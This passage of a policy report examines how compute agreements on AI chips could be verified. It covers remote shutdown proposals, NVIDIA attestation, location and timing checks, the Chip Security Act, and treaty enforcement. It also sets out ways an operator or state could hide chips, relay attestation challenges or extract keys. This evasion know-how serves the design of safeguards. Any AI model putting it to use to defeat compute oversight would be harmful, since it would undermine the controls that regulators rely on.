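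Governments could share the key, but the voting rule would affect who could shut down whose chips. If the United States and China both had to approve each renewal, either could shut down the other's chips. A majority vote among several states would avoid that, but a country in the minority could lose the use of its own chips. Ansari expects many states to reject any system that gives one party the power to disable chips remotely, and notes that nobody has designed a shared version in detail.

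Baker and colleagues describe a less drastic option. A small number of the operator's own chips would issue the licences, and the verifier would monitor all communication with those chips. The verifier could see which chips were in use but could not switch any off. This seems better between rivals than a shared kill switch, because it supplies the evidence an agreement needs and leaves the response to governments. The operator would still need backup licensing chips in secure places in case someone sabotaged the main ones.

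These concerns became a public dispute in 2025. In May, members of both parties in Congress introduced the Chip Security Act, which Amodei later supported in his essay. According to Slashdot's *Nvidia Rejects US Demand For Backdoors in AI Chips*, the bill would require chip makers to include tracking technology and leave open the possibility of remote kill switches later.

On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA over the H20, a chip NVIDIA made for the Chinese market. The regulator mentioned the American calls for chip tracking and cited unnamed US experts who had said NVIDIA's tracking and remote shutdown technologies were "already mature", according to the translation of its statement in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*. It asked NVIDIA to explain the H20's security risks and, according to Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons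 Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025), to submit supporting material.

The statements in these reports include no technical evidence of a backdoor. About eight months later, Ansari's survey rated software-based location checks as close to ready but remote shutdown as still needing research. Suspicion alone may still have affected sales. Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reported in August that Chinese authorities had discouraged companies from using the H20, especially for government work.

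NVIDIA denied that its chips contained any such feature and opposed adding one. Its *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argued that a built-in control would be a permanent weakness that hackers could exploit, and would damage trust in American technology. The main precedent it cited was the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip that the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993 with a way for the government to read messages. Researchers found serious flaws in the chip. NVIDIA compared a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake. It prefers optional software that customers control.

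This is a strong argument against secret access and one government holding a switch. It applies much less to secure boot, which NVIDIA already builds into its chips, or to software that records jobs with the operator's knowledge. But optional software would not be enough for a treaty, because an operator who wanted to cheat could leave it off.

Supporters of hardware checks answer that openness can prevent many of these abuses. In *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, Ammann and Dalrymple argue that such checks could protect privacy and make it easier to sell chips abroad, since sellers would have less reason to fear misuse. They want a publicly backed, open research programme to develop the checks. In a talk, *flexHEG*, Dalrymple, who goes by Davidad, presents the design as security hardware that doesn't enable covert surveillance. As evidence that such software can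 be reliable, he cites a US defence research project from the 2010s that produced systems without exploitable software bugs.

An open design would answer the Clipper Chip comparison better than a secret one, but it wouldn't settle China's concern. A buyer would still have to confirm that the factory had followed the published design, and whoever held the key could still order a well-made device to do something harmful. Petrie and colleagues list "irrevocably allowed workloads" as a possible rule, meaning jobs that no later update could block. That guarantee might matter more to a hospital or a small laboratory than being able to read the source code.

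*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that the main obstacle is adoption by chip makers, not technical feasibility, and suggests subsidised trials in public services such as health systems. NVIDIA's opposition supports the view that adoption is an obstacle. But the technical obstacles look at least as serious, because there is no working prototype of FlexHEG and no reliable way to identify disguised jobs. Trials would help with both adoption and the technical problems, especially if the organisers paid independent experts to try to defeat the devices before any government made them compulsory.

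## What attestation can and cannot prove about a site

To check compliance with a rule about approved software, a verifier needs to know what each chip is running. If the operator supplied a list of versions, the verifier would have to trust that it was accurate. With attestation, the chip provides the evidence by signing a statement about itself. Site A's H100s can already do this through NVIDIA's Confidential Computing, which lets a chip process data without revealing it to the site's operator.

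NVIDIA built this feature for customers rather than inspectors. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) explains that it extends to AI chips a protection that already existed on servers' main processors. A hospital that rents chips, for example, may not want the cloud company to see its patients' records. Attestation lets the hospital check the chips before it sends them any records. If a chip doesn't respond, the hospital can keep its records private by not sending them. A verifier has a harder task, because a dishonest operator may prefer that some chips never respond.

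### An exchange with one chip

Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues (2026), in *ENCLAVEX*, describe how the exchange works on NVIDIA's H100 generation.

1. The verifier's program sends the chip a new random number, called a nonce.
2. The chip puts the nonce in a report with measurements of its firmware and settings. A measurement is a short code calculated from a piece of software, and any change to the software changes the code.
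3. The chip signs the report with an attestation key. It creates this key at start-up and signs it with a permanent identity key built into the hardware.
4. The program follows a chain of certificates from the chip's keys back to NVIDIA, and asks an NVIDIA online service whether the company has revoked any of them.
5. The program downloads NVIDIA's reference measurements for the driver and start-up firmware named in the report, and compares them with the chip's own.

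If everything matches, a genuine NVIDIA chip was running official software when it replied. The nonce stops an operator from sending a reply it recorded earlier. The identity key makes it hard to imitate a chip in software, and the reference measurements expose altered firmware. NVIDIA likewise claims only that attestation proves the hardware is genuine and runs authentic NVIDIA firmware. An official version can still have a known flaw, so a verifier would also need its own list of approved versions.

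The checking program normally runs in a confidential virtual machine, a protected area on the server's main processor. An outside verifier has to check this area too, using keys from Intel or AMD. The verifier would therefore depend on at least two manufacturers, one for the processor and one for the AI chips. Intel (2026) offers a service that checks both in one procedure.

The protected mode can also slow the chips down. Schambach and colleagues ran a small language model on one H200 and measured a 35 to 63 per cent overhead in tokens generated per second. The overhead was lowest when the chip handled many requests at once. A test on one small model is weak evidence about large training runs, but an operator would have good reason to ask for more tests before a rule required this mode to stay on permanently.

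### From one chip to a whole server

Confidential Computing can now cover more than one chip, though older papers often describe it as limited to one. NVIDIA's Protected PCIe mode, for servers with eight H100s or H200s, places all eight chips and the four switches that connect them in one protected virtual machine. Attestation then measures the configuration of the switches as well as the chips.

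Protected PCIe doesn't encrypt data passing between the chips. Blackwell, the generation after the H100's, has hardware that encrypts these links at close to full speed, according to *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a discussion on NVIDIA's developer forum. One participant reported that systems with eight B200s were working. Intel's service lists support for attesting several chips together, for both the H100 and the B200.

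Site A would have 512 of these protected machines, containing 4,096 chips and 2,048 switches. Software could query all of them automatically, so the number of devices isn't a serious obstacle, but each reply covers only one server.

### Declarations, caps and software

Attestation is a better way to check a declaration than reading labels, because the identity key stays with the chip. If NVIDIA supplied a table linking identity keys to serial numbers, the verifier could match each reply to an entry in the register. The verifier would also notice if the same chip replied for two sites.

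NVIDIA's *Attestation* requires an H100 or newer, so the 200 older A100s in the fuller count of Site A would have no valid way to reply. The verifier would have to check them by hand.

Attestation helps much less with checking a cap on cluster size. Suppose a rule required Site A to be split into four separate parts of 1,024 chips each. The verifier would receive 128 valid server reports from each part, but these would not show whether a cable joined two parts. The reports cover the chips and switches inside a server, while the links between servers run through separate network cards and switches. A chip can report a connection only if some hardware measures it. Someone has to trace the cables until network equipment can measure connections reliably or chips come in fixed sets that block outside connections.

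Attestation is best suited to checking the approved-software requirement, though it mainly covers the lower layers of the software. NVIDIA's measurements identify the firmware and driver but not the training code. Schambach and colleagues point out that, in a common cloud arrangement, an administrator can enter a protected machine while it is running.

Their own system, ENCLAVEX, adds software that measures the AI application itself and releases decryption keys only if the result matches an agreed policy. This would let a verifier recognise a program it had already examined, but it would not help with a developer's private training code unless the verifier had seen that code or received the kind of workload certificate described earlier.

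A reply also describes the chip at only one moment. Suppose an operator restarts a chip with unapproved firmware for six hours a day. One challenge a day, at a random time, would have a 25 per cent chance of arriving during those hours, and over ten days the chance that at least one did would be about 94 per cent. To catch the operator this way, the verifier would have to treat a missing reply as a failure and set a deadline too short for the operator to restart the chip with approved firmware before replying.

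### The chip that never answers

Suppose that all 4,096 declared chips at Site A return valid replies. If nobody has stolen a key, the verifier knows that at least 4,096 genuine chips exist. It doesn't know whether the site has a 4,097th, because it challenges only the declared chips, so an undeclared one wouldn't cause a check to fail.

Attestation gives a lower limit on the number of chips, while completeness needs an upper one:

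what attestation shows: chips that exist ≥ chips that replied

what completeness requires: chips on site ≤ chips declared

Stronger encryption or more frequent challenges would make the minimum chip count more certain, but would not establish a maximum. A site with no hidden chips and a site with 64 hidden chips can both return exactly 4,096 valid replies. If the verifier put the chance of hidden chips at 20 per cent before the replies, it should not change that estimate afterwards. By contrast, in the earlier inspection example, opening 52 random server positions and finding nothing cut the same 20 per cent chance by about half.

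A verifier could send a challenge to every address on the site's network and still miss extra chips, because the operator controls the network and could block the message or keep those chips on separate cables. Schambach and colleagues leave this kind of obstruction out of their security analysis because anyone who controls the infrastructure can do it trivially. That is reasonable for a product that protects customers' data, since a blocked message reveals no secrets, but the product gives a verifier no defence against the easiest way to cheat.

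### Making a missing reply count

With a trusted production register, the verifier could identify chips that did not respond to an attestation request. NVIDIA has to certify each chip's identity key, so in principle it could keep a list of every key it has certified. If the register assigned 4,160 chips to Site A and only 4,096 responded, the verifier would know which 64 to ask about.

Some of those chips could be silent for innocent reasons. Under the earlier assumption, about four chips a week would fail at Site A, so if repairs took four weeks, about 16 would be silent at any time. The operator would have to show each one to an inspector or wait until it worked again. Epoch AI counts 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. If one in a thousand were silent for innocent reasons, the verifier would have about 20,000 unexplained chips, nearly five times the total number of chips at Site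 A.

Physical inspection works even without a complete register, because an inspector can find a chip that nobody has listed. With attestation, the inspector could also check each chip's identity by disconnecting its server from the network and attaching a trusted computer. Disconnecting the server would prevent a chip elsewhere from responding instead. The check would interrupt any job on the server, so inspectors might do it only for a sample of servers or during maintenance.

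Offline licensing would limit the use of chips that don't report. In the version Ansari describes, each chip has an allowance of operations that falls as it computes. To check that a new licence comes from the licensing authority, the chip generates a random number and accepts the licence only if the authority has signed it. If the owner never contacts the authority, the chip eventually becomes useless or very slow.

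The size of the allowance determines how long that takes:

time until the licence runs out = operations allowed ÷ (chip's speed × share of peak speed achieved)

An H100 running at 40 per cent of its 16-bit peak would use up an allowance of 10²¹ FLOP in about 29 days. If 64 hidden chips each had a new licence of this size, they could together perform 6.4 × 10²² FLOP before stopping, more than six times the level at which MIRI's draft requires approval. Daily licences would reduce the total to about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, but a failure at the licensing authority could then shut down a compliant site within a day.

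Offline licensing would not cover most chips already sold. Nobody can add the necessary circuits to a finished chip, and if the licence check came as a firmware update, the owner of a hidden chip could decline to install it. By the development estimate Ansari cites, a programme that began in January 2027 would put licensed chips into widespread use between mid-2032 and early 2035. Makers would be selling unlicensed chips for much of the time until then. At its rate in the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom alone would ship about 44 million more H100-equivalents by mid-2032. Offline licensing could eventually make hidden chips a smaller problem, but under an agreement signed soon, inspectors would need other ways to find the existing ones.

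### Relays, makers and extracted keys

A valid reply doesn't show where the chip is. Site A's operator could move 64 declared chips to a hidden building and forward the verifier's challenges to them. The replies would pass every check because the right chips had signed them. The nonce wouldn't prevent this, because it only stops an operator from reusing an old reply. The verifier would need to combine attestation with an inspection or a location test.

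The verifier also has to trust the chip's maker. NVIDIA certifies the identity keys, runs the service that lists revoked certificates, and publishes the reference measurements. If NVIDIA approved firmware with a hidden function, that firmware would pass attestation. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) notes that the firmware is also closed to outsiders. Independent researchers have had to reverse-engineer parts of the system to understand it.

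NVIDIA has little reason to risk its business for one dishonest customer, but a government might order a chipmaker in its own country to help it cheat. In an agreement between the United States and China, China would have to trust evidence from NVIDIA's chips, and the United States would have to trust evidence from Huawei's. Baker and colleagues list untrusted suppliers among the severe problems for on-chip checks. Inspectors could scan a finished chip and compare its layout with a published design, but Baker and colleagues class this as an open research problem.

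Someone with enough skill and physical access to a chip may also be able to extract its keys and use them to produce valid replies for the chip after it has left the site.

These weaknesses matter much less for domestic regulation than for a treaty. A company that tampers with chips risks prosecution, and its employees might report it. It would also have to attack the hardware, which is harder than editing a spreadsheet. A government that wants to cheat on a treaty can give a laboratory years to defeat attestation and can stop its own police from investigating. Monfared and colleagues point out that NVIDIA puts advanced physical attacks outside the scope of Confidential Computing. Baker and colleagues expect that states could probably get around on-chip checks until much more research has been done. Attestation today is therefore good evidence about a company's declared chips, but it can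 only support other evidence about a rival state's.

### Identifying a chip by its timing

Researchers have also looked for ways to check chips without a secret key. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) tested one such method on five rented chips: a V100, an H200, a B200 and two graphics cards, the RTX 5090 and RTX PRO 6000. The method is meant to help customers check that a cloud company supplied the chip it advertised.

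A chip contains many small processing units, each at a slightly different distance from each part of the memory. Alpay and Alpay's program measures how long every unit takes to read from various memory locations, and the resulting map of delays serves as a fingerprint. The program summarises the map, adds evidence about location, and produces a small certificate that a verifier can check without an AI chip of its own.

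The map was very stable during six hours at full load on the RTX 5090, with the typical delay varying by 0.09 clock cycles, or about 0.025 per cent. The method also assigned all 358 processing units on the two graphics cards to the correct card, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds because the cards are different models with different numbers of units, 170 and 188.

Alpay and Alpay didn't test whether the method can tell apart two chips of the same model, and rely on earlier research for that. Site A would be a demanding test because its 4,096 H100s form about 8.4 million pairs. Even if only one pair in a million looked alike, the verifier could confuse the chips in about eight pairs.

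The method may be more useful for checking the type of chip. The B200's processing units split into two groups of 74, with a delay of about 30 cycles for reading across the divide. The H200's split into two groups of 66, and the V100's showed no split. Type matters because a B200 has more than twice an H100's computing capacity, so an operator who declared B200s as H100s would hide more than half of that capacity.

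The certificate cannot prove that every chip is accounted for, because it covers only chips on which someone runs the program. Alpay and Alpay acknowledge that a host can refuse to run it or cut the power. Cloud customers run the program themselves to check the cloud company, but a verifier at Site A would depend on the operator it suspects to run it. The certificate shows that nobody has altered the timings since they were recorded, but that alone doesn't prove that the chip in question produced them.

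### Checking whether a chip is busy

Monfared and colleagues test what a chip is doing rather than which chip it is. They assume the server and the chip may both be untrustworthy, and give the chip a task that takes a predictable amount of time. If the answer is late, the chip may be busy with something else.

| Test | What the chip does | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Search puzzle | Tries many numbers until one meets a condition | Times vary, so it needs many samples |
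| Delay puzzle | Performs steps that must follow one another | Uses power continuously |
| Matrix puzzle | Multiplies large matrices, as AI models do | Uses a lot of power |
| Memory test | Reads data that should be in the chip's fast memory | Occupies most of that memory |

The memory test seems the most practical. The verifier fills 60 of an H100's 80 gigabytes of memory with random data, then asks at unpredictable times for a calculation that depends on it. If the operator has moved the data to the server's ordinary memory to make room for a model, the calculation takes longer. Across 550 tests on an H100, the delay was more than 350 milliseconds. Loading a model with 72 billion parameters pushed some of the data out of the chip's memory and noticeably slowed the replies. The test used little extra power.

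This could help with the problem of unaccounted chip-hours from the previous section. If Site A's certificates accounted for only 90 per cent of its chip-hours, the operator might say that about 410 chips had been idle. A verifier could fill those chips' memory and test them at random. The chips would still have 20 gigabytes free, enough for a small model, so the test would limit hidden work but not rule it out.

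Monfared and colleagues haven't measured how often their tests would wrongly flag or clear an operator, and they don't present them as cryptographic proof. Testing 410 chips about once a minute would mean roughly 590,000 tests a day, so even if only one in 100,000 gave a false alarm, there would be about six false alarms a day.

Undeclared chips could also undermine the test. Monfared and colleagues use tiny rounding differences to identify the model of chip that answered, but these don't distinguish one H100 from another. An operator with 64 hidden H100s could use them to answer for 64 declared chips that were busy with forbidden work. The verifier would see 4,096 satisfactory results and have no reason to suspect that the site had more chips.

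### Checking where a chip is

A location test, as explained earlier, uses the delay in a chip's reply to limit how far it can be from a computer at a known place, called a landmark:

greatest possible distance = ½ × round-trip time × signal speed in fibre

Signals in optical fibre travel about 200,000 kilometres per second, so each millisecond of round-trip time allows up to 100 kilometres between a landmark and the chip. The maximum distance from each landmark defines a circle around it, and the chip must be where all the circles overlap.

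Alpay and Alpay tried this with three rented machines and also tested whether the method would reject a set of false locations.

| Machine | Landmarks used | Radius of smallest circle | Distance from claimed site | False locations rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B200 | 168 | 79 km | Within 44 km | All |
| V100 | 167 | 298 km | Within 270 km | All |
| Machine in Sofia | 30 | 3,168 km | Not estimated | All except Reykjavik |

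Accuracy depends on having a landmark nearby. The B200 and V100 tests used devices from RIPE Atlas, a public global measurement network, as landmarks. In the B200 test, one device reported a reply too fast to be physically possible, apparently because its registered location was wrong, and Alpay and Alpay discarded it. A verifier would do better to run its own landmarks, since an operator might register false ones.

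An operator can add delay but cannot remove it, so a fast reply proves that something near the landmark answered, while a slow one proves very little. To check that the right chip answered, the verifier could time a signed attestation. A computer near the landmark could not sign the nonce without the chip's key, and forwarding the nonce to a distant chip would take extra time. The chip would have to sign quickly, because each millisecond of unexplained delay adds 100 kilometres to the circle's radius.

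This is accurate enough for export controls, since even an error of 270 kilometres is too small to confuse Malaysia with China. It is much less useful for checking Site A's declaration, because an accuracy of 44 kilometres would not distinguish the declared building from a warehouse across town.

In December 2025 NVIDIA announced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor their chips' performance across data centres and could indicate which country a chip is in. NVIDIA would not say whether the software could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026). It seems unlikely to do so if it is optional, because smugglers would not use it.

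### The Chip Security Act

A bill in Congress would require some form of checking for advanced chips sold abroad. The House Foreign Affairs Committee announced in *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026) that it had approved the bill on 26 March 2026. Exporters would have to adopt security mechanisms, which could include on-site audits, legal attestations or location trackers, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026). A legal attestation is a company's formal statement, not a report signed by a chip, so it does not guarantee technical evidence.

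The committee's version lets the Commerce Department choose the mechanism, as Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*. One option is "periodic" audits. Rehman, a blogger with no legal training, worries that owners could remove incriminating chips before a predictable visit. The criticism is fair, and the department could address it by requiring random or short-notice audits.

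The strictest option would have each chip signal its location when it comes online. An owner could prevent the signal by keeping the chip offline, just as Site A's operator could keep a chip from answering a challenge. But an exporter knows which chips it has sold, so it would at least notice that an expected signal was missing. This makes location checks more useful to an exporter with good records than to an inspector who doesn't know how many chips to expect.

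In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include NVIDIA, called the bill's chip-tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, told MIT Technology Review that NVIDIA's representatives had privately said they could track the chips. They put nothing in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond to the magazine's request to confirm his account. Alpay and Alpay's results suggest that a basic location check is feasible when the host cooperates, but nobody tried to defeat the check in these tests.

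The Congressional Budget Office expects the bill to cost the government $12 million between 2026 and 2031, mostly for ten additional staff to write rules, process licences and prepare reports. The estimate doesn't include what exporters would pay for the mechanisms.

In July 2026, lawmakers moved to include the bill and two other chip measures in the annual defence bill. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reports that China objected. The negotiated text, released on 8 December, includes all three measures, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026), a Swedish summary of press reports. As of 9 December, both houses of Congress still had to vote on the text.

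The committee's version gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement. It would apply when someone exports a chip or transfers it abroad, so it seems to leave out chips that stay with their current owners and any site inside the United States.

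## Acting on a discrepancy and guarding against abuse

At Site A, inspectors have counted 520 servers where the operator declared 512. Under MIRI's draft, omitting the eight extra servers, which hold 64 H100s, would be a breach whatever the reason. But the response should depend on the reason, because a corrected form is enough to fix a clerk's mistake, while a secret training run calls for something much stronger.

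### Explaining the extra servers

The operator may have made a clerical error, such as missing a delivery that arrived just before the declaration was due. It may have thought spares didn't count. The servers may belong to a tenant that keeps its own records, or someone may have hidden them on purpose.

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Clerical error | The operator's own stock records include the servers | Its accounts omit them too |
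| Spares | No power or network cables, and few hours of use | Recent jobs in the logs |
| Tenant's equipment | A dated contract that the tenant confirms | The tenant doesn't recognise the servers |
| Concealment | Altered labels, or logs erased after inspectors arrived | Sellers, staff and accounts all agree on the servers |

Inspectors should seal the racks and copy the logs before asking about the servers, because asking first would warn anyone who had evidence to erase.

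A single suspicious detail rarely shows whether an operator is hiding something. Suppose, using invented figures, that operators omit servers from their declarations by mistake at one site in ten and deliberately at one in a hundred. If a verifier found eight undeclared servers, a mistake would be ten times as likely as concealment. If the verifier also found those servers running a training job over cables missing from the site plan, and that finding were 30 times as likely under concealment as under a mistake, concealment would become three times as likely as a mistake. A verifier therefore needs to know how often honest operators make mistakes.

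If a tenant owns the servers, the verifier also has to decide who is to blame. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring cloud companies and host governments to report violations, since they should notice them before a foreign verifier does. If they failed to report a violation, that would suggest they were involved. This inference seems fairer for large violations than for small ones, because a government could easily overlook eight servers in one building.

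### Responses short of a penalty

In an appendix on ambiguous findings, Baker and colleagues describe increasingly severe responses. At Site A, they might work as follows.

| Response | At Site A | Reason to go further |
|---|---|---|
| Query | The operator explains the eight servers | The explanation conflicts with other records |
| Correction | It adds the 64 chips to its declaration | Inspectors find more omissions |
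| Focused inspection | Inspectors open all 520 positions and visit the operator's other sites | Evidence of concealment, or a refusal |
| Suspension | The operator switches off the eight servers, or the whole site | Nobody can account for past use |
| Penalty | A fine, prosecution or loss of the chips | |

Queries work better when the two sides already have a place to discuss them. Baker and colleagues cite a study of arms control that recommended permanent commissions of experts to settle misunderstandings promptly. A focused inspection costs more than a query, but the prospect of one gives operators a reason to keep accurate records. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) responds to some ambiguous findings by counting a nuclear facility's whole inventory again.

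If the discrepancy concerns what the chips computed, the verifier can ask for more information than its automated tests normally release. The operator's own employees could check the declared code first. The verifier could later read the code directly, but the code would then no longer be confidential.

A suspension should start with the suspicious machines. At $2 per chip-hour, a rental price that Baker and colleagues use in another calculation, switching off the eight servers would cost about $3,100 a day, compared with about $200,000 for all 4,160 chips. Suspending all the chips makes sense only if the verifier suspects that the declared chips are also doing forbidden work.

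Baker and colleagues would also allow partial penalties for ambiguous cases, so that nobody can build a large violation out of many small ones. If a verifier ignored every discrepancy of up to eight servers, an operator with 100 sites could hide 6,400 chips, more than Site A holds. A running total for each operator would help prevent this. But penalising ambiguous cases is risky because some operators will be innocent. It would be fairer to respond to repeated small errors with more frequent inspections, and to fine operators only if the errors continue after a warning.

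### False alarms and missed violations

A more sensitive check will also flag more honest operators. If ten of 1,000 sites hide chips, a check that catches 95 per cent of them but flags 5 per cent of the honest sites would raise about 59 alarms, about 50 of them false. A less sensitive check might flag only five honest sites but miss three of the ten dishonest ones.

A second check can reduce this problem. If the verifier applied another test of the same quality to the 59 flagged sites, about nine dishonest sites and two or three honest ones would fail both. This is a good reason to query and inspect before imposing a penalty. But the calculation assumes that the two tests' errors are independent, and a forged delivery record might cause the same error in both.

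Automated monitoring involves the same choice. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) tests a method that compares a chip's electrical current with the pattern expected from its declared work. The monitor raises an alarm only when three of five consecutive readings look wrong. Its main detector wrongly flagged 0.6 per cent of readings while the chip was generating text. If these errors were independent, about two in every million groups of five readings would trigger a false alarm. Real errors probably cluster, so the true rate could be higher.

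The detector caught all 188 test episodes of evasion, with a median delay of three seconds. Across a range of sensitivity settings, it raised no false alarms during text generation and at most four while the chip was idle. These results depended on reference recordings of the kinds of legitimate work in the test. A new kind of legitimate job might set off alarms until the verifier had a recording of it.

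Reports from people can be false too, especially if the verifier pays for them. Baker and colleagues suggest rewarding whistleblowers only when someone can independently confirm the allegation.

### Penalties under domestic law

The 2024 US proposal had fairly weak penalties. According to Mayer Brown's *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting Development* (2024), a company that failed to report risked legal orders to produce information, and potentially a fine of up to $10,000 or up to a year in prison.

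At $30,000 per H100, the fine is about a third of the price of one chip, while the smallest cluster under the proposal would have been worth about $3 billion. Prison might worry an executive much more than the fine would worry the company, but prosecutors would have to identify the person responsible.

A more useful fine would depend on what the operator gained and how likely it was to be caught:

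smallest deterrent fine = gain from hiding chips ÷ chance of detection

Site A's 64 hidden H100s would earn about $1.1 million a year if rented at $2 per chip-hour. An inspector who opened a tenth of the server positions would have a 57 per cent chance of finding at least one hidden server, so the fine would need to be about $2 million to offset that income on average. This calculation counts only rental income, and a company that expected a secret model to put it ahead of its rivals might risk a much larger fine. Losing the chips or the right to operate would be a stronger deterrent for such a company.

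Penalties should also give honest operators a reason to correct their mistakes. If the operator of Site A reported the eight servers before anyone found them, a regulator could accept the correction without a fine. Waiving the fine after an inspection had found the servers would encourage operators to wait and see whether they were caught.

### The timetable in MIRI's draft

Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a government that suspects another sends it a notice. The suspected government has 36 hours to acknowledge the notice and five days to explain, compared with ten days for a similar reply under the Chemical Weapons Convention. If the explanation isn't good enough, the matter can go to the draft's Executive Council, which may approve a challenge inspection. The host country must then give inspectors access within 24 hours.

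While they wait, other governments may watch the site and inspect people and vehicles leaving it. This would make it hard to remove servers, but the operator could still erase data. The draft sets no deadline for the council's decision, so the full procedure would take at least six days if the suspected government used all five of its days.

The damage an operator could do in that time depends on how many chips it has. At the 8-bit speeds assumed earlier, 64 H100s could perform about 3.3 × 10²² FLOP in six days, about 3 per cent of the draft's prohibited level of 10²⁴. A hidden cluster of 100,000 H100s would reach that level in under three hours. A good timetable would therefore set shorter deadlines for larger suspected clusters.

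Six of the eight treaty proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include challenge inspections. Ansari notes that physical inspections need a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. MIRI's draft allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in each country. Declared sites such as Site A would already have continuous monitoring, so the limit matters mainly for suspected hidden sites. If one suspicion in ten were correct, 20 inspections would have an 88 per cent chance of finding at least one real violation, but they could not cover hundreds of small hidden sites.

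If the council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring, make the country give up hardware or call for sanctions. The draft also authorises "Protective Actions", which include cyberattacks, seizure of chips and military strikes. These are a last resort. Except in emergencies, governments should first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. A government that takes a Protective Action must publish its reasons and the conditions under which it will stop.

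### When the United States or China is the suspect

Every challenge inspection needs the approval of both the United States and China. If American intelligence found a suspicious building in China, China could veto the inspection. It could also reject individual inspectors, since the inspected country has to approve them. The council's decisions require consensus, so China could presumably also block a formal finding against itself. The United States would have the same powers over inspections and findings on its own territory.

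The other government would still have its own intelligence and all the information the agreement's technical body held. It could also treat a veto as evidence of a violation. Baker and colleagues note that in nuclear verification, a violation can be presumed when a country refuses to cooperate. But a government might use its veto to protect a real military secret, so a veto alone would be weak evidence.

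The draft lets a government with credible evidence take Protective Actions without the council's prior approval. The council reviews these actions afterwards, but the government that took them could presumably veto a finding against itself. A dispute between the two most important members could therefore escalate quickly from a blocked inspection to unilateral sanctions or force. This is a serious weakness, because the milder collective responses would fail when they were most needed.

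The Chemical Weapons Convention has a better rule. A challenge inspection requested by a member goes ahead unless three quarters of the 41-member Executive Council, or 31 members, vote within 12 hours to stop it. If MIRI's two-member council followed the same principle, an inspection would go ahead unless both governments objected. Each could then inspect the other, while the limit of 20 inspections a year would discourage harassment.

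Scher and colleagues designed the council around the two countries' power over AI, and argue that the agreement is impossible without them. By joining the Chemical Weapons Convention, both countries have already accepted inspections that neither can veto alone, though they would be reluctant to let foreigners into sensitive data centres.

### What happened when declarations proved false

Nuclear inspectors have discovered false declarations, but this has not always led to compliance. In the early 1990s, the IAEA demanded a special inspection after receiving intelligence about undeclared plutonium production in North Korea. *The Open-Weight Paradox* explains that the agency can begin such an inspection when it lacks the information it needs to do its job. North Korea refused the inspection, and later left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and tested nuclear weapons.

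Intelligence from member states also helped to expose undeclared uranium enrichment in Iran. The UN Security Council imposed sanctions several times. Sanctions and negotiation led Iran to accept limits on its programme in 2015, after which most sanctions ended, but the dispute continued. Scher and colleagues describe this case as a precedent for their own enforcement measures. They also cite the American and Israeli air strikes of June 2025 and Stuxnet, a computer program that destroyed many Iranian centrifuges in 2010 and was reportedly an operation by the same two countries.

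Iraq provides examples of both kinds of error. After the 1991 Gulf War, UN inspectors oversaw the destruction of Iraq's banned weapons, and Iraq's failure to cooperate eventually led to an American and British bombing campaign in 1998. Five years later, a US-led coalition invaded Iraq over weapons stockpiles that searches afterwards failed to find. A country that has made false declarations may find it very hard to get others to believe a true one later.

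Chemical weapons inspections have depended heavily on political decisions. The Washington think tank FDD (2021) notes that the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons cannot demand access to an undeclared site, so a member state has to request a "challenge inspection". After a chemical attack in the Syrian town of Douma in April 2018, the United States and its allies launched air strikes within a week. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that they should have requested an inspection instead. No member had requested a challenge inspection by then, although the convention had been in force for 21 years.

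The organisation's investigators later found reasonable grounds to believe that Syrian government forces were responsible for several attacks in March 2017. According to Arms Control Law's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention*, this was the first time the organisation's staff had formally accused a member of using chemical weapons. The council adopted a decision on Syria by 29 votes to three, with nine abstentions. FDD reports that Russia delayed the organisation's work but did not halt it. Under MIRI's consensus rule, a single government could both delay such work and halt it.

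These cases are an imperfect guide to AI. A large hidden cluster could complete a forbidden training run in days, while the nuclear disputes lasted for decades. The targets of military action were also much weaker than the countries that attacked them. An American strike on a Chinese data centre, or the reverse, could start a war between nuclear powers, so the threat of force is least credible against the two countries with the most AI chips.

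### Inspecting without taking secrets

An inspector looking for hidden servers at Site A might also see network designs, customers' names or a developer's code. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, describes a trade-off between transparency and security, in which the openness a state needs to demonstrate compliance can make it less secure.

Managed access lets inspectors answer a specific question while the site limits what else they can see. At Site A, the operator could turn off screens and cover customers' labels while an escorted inspector opens racks and reads serial numbers. Baker and colleagues note that escorts have accompanied nuclear arms control inspectors for decades. The operator should not be able to refuse access to a whole room because of one secret inside it. It could instead cover the sensitive equipment or propose another way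 to count the chips.

Checking code and models is harder because they are themselves the secrets to be protected. Baker and colleagues suggest checking them on a small "trusted cluster" that both sides secure. The verifier would supply and run the computers, while the operator would guard the building, block radio signals and control what information leaves.

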